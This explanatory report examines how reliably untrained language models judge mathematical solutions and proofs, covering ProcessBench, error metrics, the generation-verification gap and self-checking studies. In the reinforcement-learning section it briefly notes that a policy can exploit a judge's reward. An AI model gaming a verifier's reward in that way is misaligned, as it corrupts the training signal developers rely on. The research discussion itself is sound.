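# Can general language models check reasoning without being trained to?

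## What a zero-shot judge does and how its reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to solve mathematics problems, write code and answer scientific questions, and the solutions often have many steps, any of which may be wrong. Checking them by hand is slow, and for hard mathematics it takes an expert. One way to save this effort is to ask a second language model, or the same one again, whether the solution is correct. A general model that does this from a prompt alone, with no training for the task and no graded examples in the prompt, is a zero-shot judge. A trained verifier, by contrast, is a model whose developers adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine its output) specifically to assess solutions. Researchers disagree about how much the extra training helps.

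Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained models to estimate the probability that a solution to a school word problem was right, and used those estimates to pick the best of 100 attempts. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used labels for individual steps and released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human judgments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instead proposed prompting general models to rate chatbot answers, and reported that strong ones agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That result concerns which of two chat replies people prefer, so it gives little guidance on whether a model can find the false step in a proof.

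### One wrong step

Take a small problem. A baker makes 3 trays of 24 rolls, sells 16 rolls, and packs the rest into bags of 8. How many bags does she fill? Suppose a language model offers this solution:

- Step 0: 3 × 24 = 72, so she made 72 rolls.
- Step 1: 72 − 16 = 64, so 64 rolls are left.
- Step 2: 64 ÷ 8 = 8, so she fills 8 bags.

Step 1 is wrong. The remainder is 56, and the baker fills 7 bags. Step 2 is sound division applied to a bad number.

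A zero-shot judge receives the problem, the solution and an instruction, which varies between studies. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the judge is asked for the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), it is asked to write a short critique of each step, followed by "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, and told to stop at the first incorrect step. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), it is asked for a single decision on the whole proof, with an explanation.

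On the baker's problem, a competent judge following the step-by-step prompt would confirm that 3 × 24 is 72, recompute 72 − 16 as 56, mark step 1 incorrect and stop. Its written reasoning is the verification chain, and its final decision is the verdict. A short script then searches the output for the box or the step number. If the script finds neither, because the model reached its length limit, got stuck in a loop or didn't follow the format, the result is an invalid verdict and the compute used for the check is wasted.

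Chains from real judges are less direct than this. Zheng and colleagues reproduce one from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model released in late 2024. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that the cosine of n degrees equals the cosine of 568 degrees. The solution being judged correctly reduces 568 to 208, then wrongly states that an angle and 180 degrees minus that angle have the same cosine. The model lists several true identities that don't settle whether the statement is correct, tests it on an angle of 30 degrees, gets two values of opposite sign, and identifies that step as the earliest error. Human annotators had marked the same step.

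Models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A reasoning model is trained to produce long chains of thought, in which it tries approaches and goes back over its own work. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples to adapt it to one task. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

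### Kinds of checker

Comparing a trained verifier with its base model, the model it was fine-tuned from, shows the effect of training most clearly. Khalifa and colleagues make this comparison by using the same open reasoning model as a prompted judge and, after fine-tuning, as a verifier. Comparing a small verifier with a larger general model mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. "Untrained" here means only that the model has not been trained specifically to judge solutions written by others. A modern reasoning model has had a great deal of training on mathematics, and it checks its own work as part of solving problems.

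Checkers also differ in what they judge. Outcome verification judges the solution as a whole, or only its final answer. *V-STaR* (2024) follows the usage in which an outcome verifier estimates the probability that a candidate solution is correct. Process verification judges every step, and a verifier trained to do this is called a process reward model, or PRM. The two agree on the baker's problem because the wrong step makes the answer wrong. They disagree when errors cancel. If step 2 had read "64 ÷ 8 = 7", the solution would have contained two mistakes but still reached the right answer.

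Solutions with correct final answers can still contain wrong steps, and this is more common on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 18.8% for MATH, a set of competition problems. The share was 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two collections that reach olympiad level. Such errors affect verifiers trained on solutions that are labelled by their final answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training solutions this way and acknowledged that some with flawed reasoning would be marked correct. The effect is small for grade-school problems. Many proofs can't be labelled this way because they have no final answer to compare.

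Checking also differs in whether the judge gets a reference. In reference-based checking, the judge sees a model answer or a marking scheme, so for the baker's problem it only has to notice that 8 is not 7. In reference-free checking, it sees neither. Naik and colleagues chose the reference-free setting because a mathematician exploring a new question has no model answer to provide. Some judges create their own reference, such as one tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing two responses, which writes its own answer before comparing the candidates. This helps only to the extent that the judge can solve the problem, and a wrong reference could lead it to reject a correct solution.

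Comparing two responses is a different task from checking one. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes all such judging tasks with the formula R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which may be a set of scores, a ranking or a selection. Verifying a solution is the case where n = 1 and R has two possible values. A judge comparing two candidates can succeed by noticing that one is worse, but a judge given a single candidate has only the mathematics to go on.

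A checker can output a score or write out its check. Models that output scores, which the literature calls discriminative, replace or bypass the text-producing part of a language model and return a number for each step. They are fast, and the work per solution is fixed. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is right if the step scores are taken at face value. Ten steps at 0.95 each yield about 0.60, so longer solutions score lower even when no step looks suspicious.

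A model that writes out its check is called generative. A person can read the resulting verification chain, and the model can use more tokens on a harder solution. It can also produce a score. Khalifa and colleagues let the chain finish, append the question "Is the solution correct?", and read the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two. They note that such scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor measures of uncertainty. Trained verifiers come in both designs, but the zero-shot judges in these studies are generative.

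### What the verdicts are for

The oldest use is choosing among sampled solutions. In this method, usually called best-of-N, a model attempts the same problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the user keeps the one with the top score. Cobbe and colleagues kept the best of 100. When they sampled more attempts, results improved up to about 400 and then fell, which they attributed to the growing chance of sampling a wrong solution that the checker scores highly. In a variant, Khalifa and colleagues add up the scores of all attempts that reach the same final answer and pick the answer with the largest total, so that one overrated attempt cannot win alone.

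Guided search uses the checker earlier, before the solutions are finished. The system keeps several partial solutions, extends each by a step, scores the results and drops the weak ones. If the checker caught the baker's subtraction error at step 1, the system would not have to generate the steps that follow from it. Guided search requires process verification because an unfinished solution has no final answer to check.

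Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a mistake does more lasting harm. One common method, group relative policy optimization, samples a group of solutions to one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four flawed solutions and the judge passes one, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The passed solution's reward is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the update makes similar reasoning more likely. If the judge had rejected all four, the rewards would have been equal and the update would not have favored any of them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, stress that a judge's score is only a proxy for the real objective, and list exploitation of the reward among the dangers.

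The remaining use is plain grading, such as marking the proofs in a benchmark or telling a user whether to believe an answer. These uses place different demands on the checker. In best-of-N, rejecting a correct solution does little harm if the pool contains another correct one, but ranking a wrong solution first loses the problem. In plain grading, the checker sees each solution once, and no other solution can make up for a wrong rejection.

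### Counting the mistakes

A judge with two possible verdicts can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing a flawed solution, and false rejection is failing a correct one. This report uses these terms because papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Naik and colleagues call accepting a flawed proof a false negative, because they treat the judge as an error detector that has missed an error. Cobbe and colleagues, and later Lightman and colleagues, use "false positive" for a solution that final-answer checking marks as correct although its reasoning is flawed.

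Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, misleads when one class of solution is larger. For part of their study, Naik and colleagues used a set of 200 proofs, of which 140 were flawed. A judge that rejected every proof would be right 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed solutions rejected. A judge that rejects everything then scores (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%, as does one that accepts everything or, on average, one that tosses a coin.

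Any such figure depends on the cutoff between correct and flawed. Two of the three proof collections that Naik and colleagues use have human marks from 0 to 7. They count only a 7 as correct, so a proof with one small gap is classed with a proof that scores 0, and if the judge accepts it despite the gap, that counts as a false acceptance. They also report results that count a 6 as correct.

Verdict consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when asked again about the same solution. Naik and colleagues, who call it self-consistency, give the judge each proof three times with the same prompt and count the share of proofs on which all three verdicts match. If a judge gives its usual verdict on each proof 90% of the time, independently each time, all three verdicts will match on only 73% of proofs (0.9³ + 0.1³). With five repetitions, the figure drops to 59%. Consistency rates are therefore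 comparable only between studies that use the same number of repetitions. A judge that chose between two verdicts by coin toss would still score 25% with three repetitions. Consistency also does not imply accuracy, since a judge that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent.

When the judge gives a mark instead of a yes or no, researchers often report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human marks that penalises large disagreements heavily and corrects for chance:

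$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the number of solutions to which the judge gave mark i and the human gave mark j. E is the number expected if each had kept the same overall distribution of marks but the two sets of marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the difference between marks is squared, an error of one mark has weight 1 and an error of seven has weight 49. Giving 7 to proofs worth 6 therefore lowers a judge's kappa very little, but each of those proofs is a false acceptance under the rule that only a 7 is correct.

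### ProcessBench

Much of the evidence on step-by-step checking comes from ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 are for problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Models break their solutions into steps in very different ways, some with a new paragraph for every line of algebra, so the team had another model re-divide each solution into logically complete steps. They discarded any solution whose final answer changed as a result.

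Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing condition or justification. The team asked only for the earliest error because later steps are hard to label. In step 2 of the baker's solution, for example, the division is right but it uses a wrong number, so two careful people could mark the step differently.

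Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if three never agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed only 47.8% of the time. The annotators also had reference solutions, because without them they hesitated on the harder problems. The models under test don't get reference solutions, so the benchmark compares their judgments with labels that experts made using more information. Zheng and colleagues concede that some labels may still be wrong, especially for olympiad-level problems.

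The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the right step and *b* is the share of correct solutions for which it reports no error. The paper calls this score F1, a name that elsewhere usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

ProcessBench uses a harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A judge that always answers "no error" has *b* = 100% and *a* = 0, so it scores zero, as does a judge that finds fault with everything. The small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct came close to the first case on Omni-MATH, where it accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions and located 0.9% of the errors. Its ProcessBench score was 1.8, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 49.6.

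A model that correctly judges a solution to be flawed but names step 2 instead of step 1 gets no credit, so 100% minus *a* overstates the rate of false acceptance. The headline figures for open general models come from a majority vote over eight answers, while those for GPT-4o and o1-mini, OpenAI's closed models, come from one answer each. A verifier that outputs scores needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For two of the verifiers, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K problems and applied it to the harder subsets as well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), one of the recent papers that still report the ProcessBench score, flags the first step whose score falls below 0.5.

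### The same judge on easy and hard problems

Balanced accuracy and the ProcessBench score both measure the judge's performance, but a user with an accepted solution wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That also depends on what share of the judged solutions were correct to begin with.

A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of flawed ones has a balanced accuracy of 85%. It might check two sets of 1,000 solutions, one with 500 correct and the other with only 100.

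| | 500 of 1,000 correct | 100 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 450 | 90 |
| Flawed solutions accepted | 100 | 180 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 82% | 33% |
| Share of rejected solutions that are flawed | 89% | 99% |

The same judge, with a balanced accuracy of 85%, is used in both columns. Yet on the hard problems, two of every three solutions it passes are wrong, because so many of the solutions it checked were flawed. These figures are also optimistic, since they are calculated as if the judge worked as well on hard problems as on easy ones.

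With *p* for the share of solutions that are correct, *t* for the share of correct ones accepted and *f* for the rate of false acceptance, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is small, the share of accepted solutions that are correct depends mostly on *f*. In the second column, accepting all 100 correct solutions would raise that share only from 33% to 36%, while halving false acceptance from 20% to 10% would raise it to 50%. On problems near the limit of what models can solve, a judge that is too lenient is therefore worse than one that is too strict. The rejections in the second column are almost always right, so even a mediocre judge can be useful for filtering out wrong solutions.

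### The argument for training a verifier

Khalifa and colleagues make a version of the case for dedicated training. Spelled out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Untrained judges are unreliable.
2. Cheaper remedies do not suffice.
3. Training repairs the faults.
4. The repair lasts, on new problems and as general models improve.

The conclusion needs all of them, and people who accept one may well reject the next.

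Whether a judge is too unreliable depends on its use, because some uses tolerate more error than others. The cause of the errors also matters. A low score on ProcessBench may mean that the model can't see the mistake, that the prompt was poorly worded, or that the model hit its token limit before giving a verdict, and each of these should be handled differently.

Naik and colleagues dispute the claim about cheaper remedies. They argue that small open models already have most of the ability they need to check proofs and that better prompts can bring it out without training. However, their method puts each proof to the model twelve times. The longest fine-tuning run that Khalifa and colleagues report took four and a half hours on one graphics processor, after which each check needs one chain. But the fine-tuning also used step labels that Lightman and colleagues had paid people to produce.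 Someone who checks a few hundred proofs and someone who rewards a model through millions of training samples could reasonably disagree about which method is cheaper.

To show that training repairs the faults, a study has to hold the base model, prompt and token budget fixed and identify what improved. Fine-tuning on tidy examples could teach a model to finish within the token budget and put its verdict in the required box. That alone would raise its score, because invalid verdicts get no credit, even if the model became no better at checking steps such as 72 − 16 = 56.

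The hardest premise to establish is that a trained verifier's advantage will last. A developer trains the verifier on one sort of problem, usually school or competition mathematics, with solutions written by particular models. Users will then give it other problems, with solutions from newer models. General models also keep improving at no cost to the verifier's owner. A verifier that beats its own base model may still lose to the general model released six months later, and its owner would then have to choose between retraining it and switching to the newer model.

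## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

The simplest argument that trained verifiers are unnecessary is that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model that can solve a problem should be able to check someone else's solution. If so, any good solver can already check solutions well, and each new general model improves checking without extra training for it.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument that checking is easier. Solving a problem means constructing a chain of valid deductions from its premises to a target, while checking a solution only means testing whether each step in a given chain is valid. If a solution takes ten steps and each step offers five plausible moves, a solver faces nearly ten million possible chains, but a checker only has to test the ten steps in one of them.

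In computer science, the class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, including some that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is among the hardest problems in this class. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication.

### Cheap tests and missing steps

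In these examples, the solution contains everything needed to check it, and the check is a fixed routine. For instance, a program can check a filled Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Since a program can do this without a language model, the argument that checking is easier than finding is strongest for the tasks where a language model is least needed as a judge.

Proofs in ordinary language leave out steps. If a proof states that a sequence is "clearly bounded", the checker has to find the missing reason or work out that there isn't one, which is itself problem-solving. Claims of completeness are also hard to check. If a solution is supposed to list every whole number that satisfies an equation, substituting each listed number is easy, but confirming that none is missing can take as much work as solving the original problem. A checker given only a final answer,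 such as that the baker fills 8 bags, has no reasoning to inspect and has to do the calculation itself.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Filtering solutions with a prompted judge helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) and two sets of school-level mathematics problems. It helped less on general knowledge and specialist science, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the solver, and on matrix multiplication. A matrix product can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, although the paper explains the weaker result by saying that no shortcut exists. A judge benefits only if it uses this shortcut, so the existence of a quick test doesn't settle how well a model will check.

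### Early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model doesn't give the right answer the first time if it can recognize its own mistakes. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again based on the review, for up to two rounds and with no outside feedback. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and the other models on a random 200 from each.

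| Model and task | First answer correct | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones because they could not properly judge their own reasoning.

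However, the experiment tests judging and rewriting together, and the wording of the review prompt mattered a good deal. After one review, Llama-2's score on GSM8K ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% across three wordings. With the mildest wording, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Some of the drop in scores probably came from prompts that encouraged the model to change its answer.

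Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) measured the judging separately in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. Their task was graph coloring, which means assigning a color to each point in a network so that no two connected points match. Checking a coloring means going through the connections one at a time. They built 100 networks of 10 to 17 points, with 24 connections on average, and GPT-4 colored 16 of them correctly in one attempt each. When GPT-4 reviewed its own colorings and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, only one final answer was correct.

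GPT-4 produced a correct coloring at some point in 40 of those runs, but as a judge it recognized none of them. In 39, it wrongly claimed that some pairs of points were connected and had the same color. The remaining run ended with a correct answer only because the rounds ran out. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a fixed set of 500 colorings, 118 of them correct. It accepted 30, of which 5 were correct. The prompt also asked whether each coloring used as few colors as possible, which can be a much harder question, but most mistakes were about which points were connected.

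In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on three more tasks: the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24; Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks; and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same planning task with unrelated words. The balanced accuracies below follow from the error rates they reported.

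| Task | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 84% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 83% |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 49% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 51% |

A program does the same work to check a plan in either version of Blocksworld, but GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of the correct plans in the ordinary version and 97.1% in the disguised one. The amount of work a program needs was therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-4 would check a plan. Stechly and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that computational complexity should be irrelevant to a language model insofar as it retrieves text resembling what it has seen. GPT-4 may instead have attempted the check but lost track of the facts once familiar words no longer helped. Either explanation weakens the argument that models should be able to check solutions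 because checking is easier than finding them.

Self-review did help on ordinary Blocksworld, where it raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 55%. That was not far below the 60% GPT-4 reached when a program marked each plan only as right or wrong.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the loose idea that checking is easier into a quantity that researchers can measure. Take a generator *G* that writes solutions and a verifier *V* that assigns each solution *y* to a problem *x* a weight *w*(*x*, *y*), zero or more. Reweighting the generator's solutions gives a new distribution:

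$$G_V(y \mid x) \propto G(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

If *J* is the average score of a distribution over all problems, with 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(G,V) = J(G_V) - J(G)$$

In words, it is the improvement from filtering the generator's solutions through the verifier. For a single problem, writing *u* for the score, the improvement works out as

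$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

It is positive exactly when correct solutions tend to get higher weights than wrong ones. A yes-or-no judge gives accepted solutions a weight of 1 and rejected ones 0. With *p* again for the share of solutions that are correct, *t* for the share of correct ones accepted and *f* for the rate of false acceptance, the improvement becomes

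$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Filtering solutions with a judge raises the share that are correct only if the generator solves the problem sometimes but not always, and the judge accepts correct solutions more often than flawed ones. The second condition is the same as having a balanced accuracy above 50%. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct colorings and 6.5% of the flawed ones, so filtering with such a judge slightly lowers the share of correct solutions.

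A positive gap means only that the verdicts carry some information about which solutions are right, not that checking is easier than solving. The information also has to separate solutions to the same problem. A judge that approved every solution to easy problems and none to hard ones could score well on a test that mixed the two, but it would not help choose among ten attempts at one problem.

The gain from checking also depends on how much room the generator has to improve. The judge in the earlier example, with a balanced accuracy of 85%, raises a generator's accuracy from 50% to 82%, but it adds about 4 points when the generator is already right 95% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the distance to a perfect score.

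They measured both on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 solutions per problem. The models were pretrained but not instruction-tuned, and the prompts included four worked examples, so they were not strictly zero-shot judges. On grade-school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method of checking. With the more stable methods, a model's relative gap on its own solutions grew with the computing power used for pretraining.

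On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model can't check an answer against a fact it doesn't know. On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, three Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing from filtering. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles outright, but filtering raised its score by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data includes checked mathematics but few checked Sudokus, so only the largest models have enough general reasoning ability to check Sudokus without that exposure. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

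### Which solutions are hard to judge

In practice, *t* and *f* depend on the problem and on who wrote the solution, though the formula treats them as fixed properties of the judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variation in Verification*, using 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both solver and judge. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language.

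Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, and their average success rate on a problem measured its difficulty. The judges then saw eight of each model's attempts per problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. An invalid verdict counted as half an acceptance, so a judge that never finished would have scored 50%.

Judges accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no consistent relation to difficulty. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to judges solving the problem themselves and using their own answer as a reference, since that answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. To test this, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct answers and had it look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's verification chains. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct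 solution.

That leaves most false rejections unexplained, and some may not be errors. The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, but it instructs the judge to identify any mistakes. If the judge rejects a solution because of a faulty step and the final answer is correct, the study records a false rejection. This will happen more often on hard problems, where Zheng and colleagues found that solutions with correct final answers more often contain faulty steps.

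The solver's strength had a larger effect on the other kind of error, accepting wrong solutions. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. If half the solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those, an accepted solution is 74% likely to be correct at the first rate and 52% likely at the second, which is barely better than the 50% without checking.

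Stronger solvers mostly fail on harder problems, which could have produced the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by comparing solvers only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. They also had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in stronger solvers' work. A strong model's wrong solution is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there. The Qwen example may overstate the effect, since a Qwen model is judging another Qwen model and may miss the same errors it makes, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

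The argument that checking is easier than solving depends most on how far a judge's own solving ability carries over to judging. Averaged over all problems, better solvers were clearly better judges. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, the relation was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9, but it broke down at both ends of the difficulty scale. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as solving ability rose. In one band of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged almost equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points, so being able to solve a problem was not enough to see what was wrong with someone else's attempt.

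A judge that checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the two can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. It accepts about half of the wrong answers, which match its choice, and rejects the other half, so its balanced accuracy is (0 + 50) / 2 = 25%. With ten options, the same judge would reach about 44%, because two wrong answers would rarely match. Zhou and colleagues give this mechanism as the reason their judges fell below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems.

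These patterns affect which solvers and judges are worth pairing. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-2 27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma-2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the weaker model's mistakes. With strong solvers, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of the small Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, since neither judge added more than about 10 points.

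### Checking one's own work

A model that checks its own solution uses the same knowledge it used to find the solution. If it has learned a false identity about cosines, it may use that identity to solve the problem and again to confirm the solution. Repeating the work catches random slips but not a mistake the model would make every time. A judge with different training may have different gaps, which makes its second opinion more useful.

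Lu and colleagues compared how well models judge their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's original accuracy. Gains were smallest for self-checking and largest across families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were as text, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the models came from different families.

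GPT-4 did almost the reverse on graph coloring, rejecting nearly every correct answer it had produced. Lu and colleagues suggest that the change comes from reasoning models. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The errors that remain in a reasoning model's answer are therefore mostly ones its own checking has missed.

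After reasoning training, Qwen3's average solving accuracy rose by 35.4% and Qwen2.5's by 8.2%. In both families, the trained models rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones. They gained less from checking their own solutions but became better at checking those from other families. Self-checking helped less partly because a more accurate solver has less room to improve, but that can't explain why the models accepted more of their own wrong solutions. The study discards every output without a boxed answer within 8,192 tokens, so it leaves out cases where a reasoning model reached the limit before giving a verdict.

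Longer reasoning didn't remove the patterns Zhou and colleagues had found in ordinary models. They repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where the models reason at length before answering. Both models became better at rejecting wrong solutions as problems got easier, which the ordinary models had not done consistently, but they still accepted more of the wrong solutions when a strong solver had written them.

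*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that, across three models and six benchmarks, training a model only to produce answers did not bring a matching improvement in its ability to judge them, even on the same task. This is evidence against checking being simply an easier part of solving, because training a model to solve problems should then improve its checking too. Training a model only to judge its own solutions made it solve problems about as well as the answer-trained version, sometimes better, and with much shorter reasoning. Taken with the results on Qwen, this suggests that as general models progress without being trained to check, they will improve more at checking other models' work than at checking their own.

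## How accurately untrained models check solutions and proofs

Five prompted general models scored higher than every trained verifier that Zheng and colleagues tested on ProcessBench in December 2024. Both kinds of model checked the same solutions. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
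| Math-Shepherd 7B, trained | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B, trained | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
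| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Prompted as a judge, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 19.9. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned it on PRM800K, a set of human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, after removing every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. Fine-tuning raised the model's average to 56.5. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about ten times as large, scored higher still, reaching 61.2 with only a prompt.

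The other trained verifiers did worse, especially on olympiad problems, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the training labels were the cause. Math-Shepherd learned from labels that no person had checked. Its developers labeled each step by estimating how often a model continuing from it would reach the right answer. These labels depend on which model is used, and a wrong step is marked correct whenever the model reaches the right answer anyway. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still reported a very low ProcessBench score for a step-scorer trained on machine-made labels. The best result in that comparison came from a Qwen verifier trained with many additional step labels.

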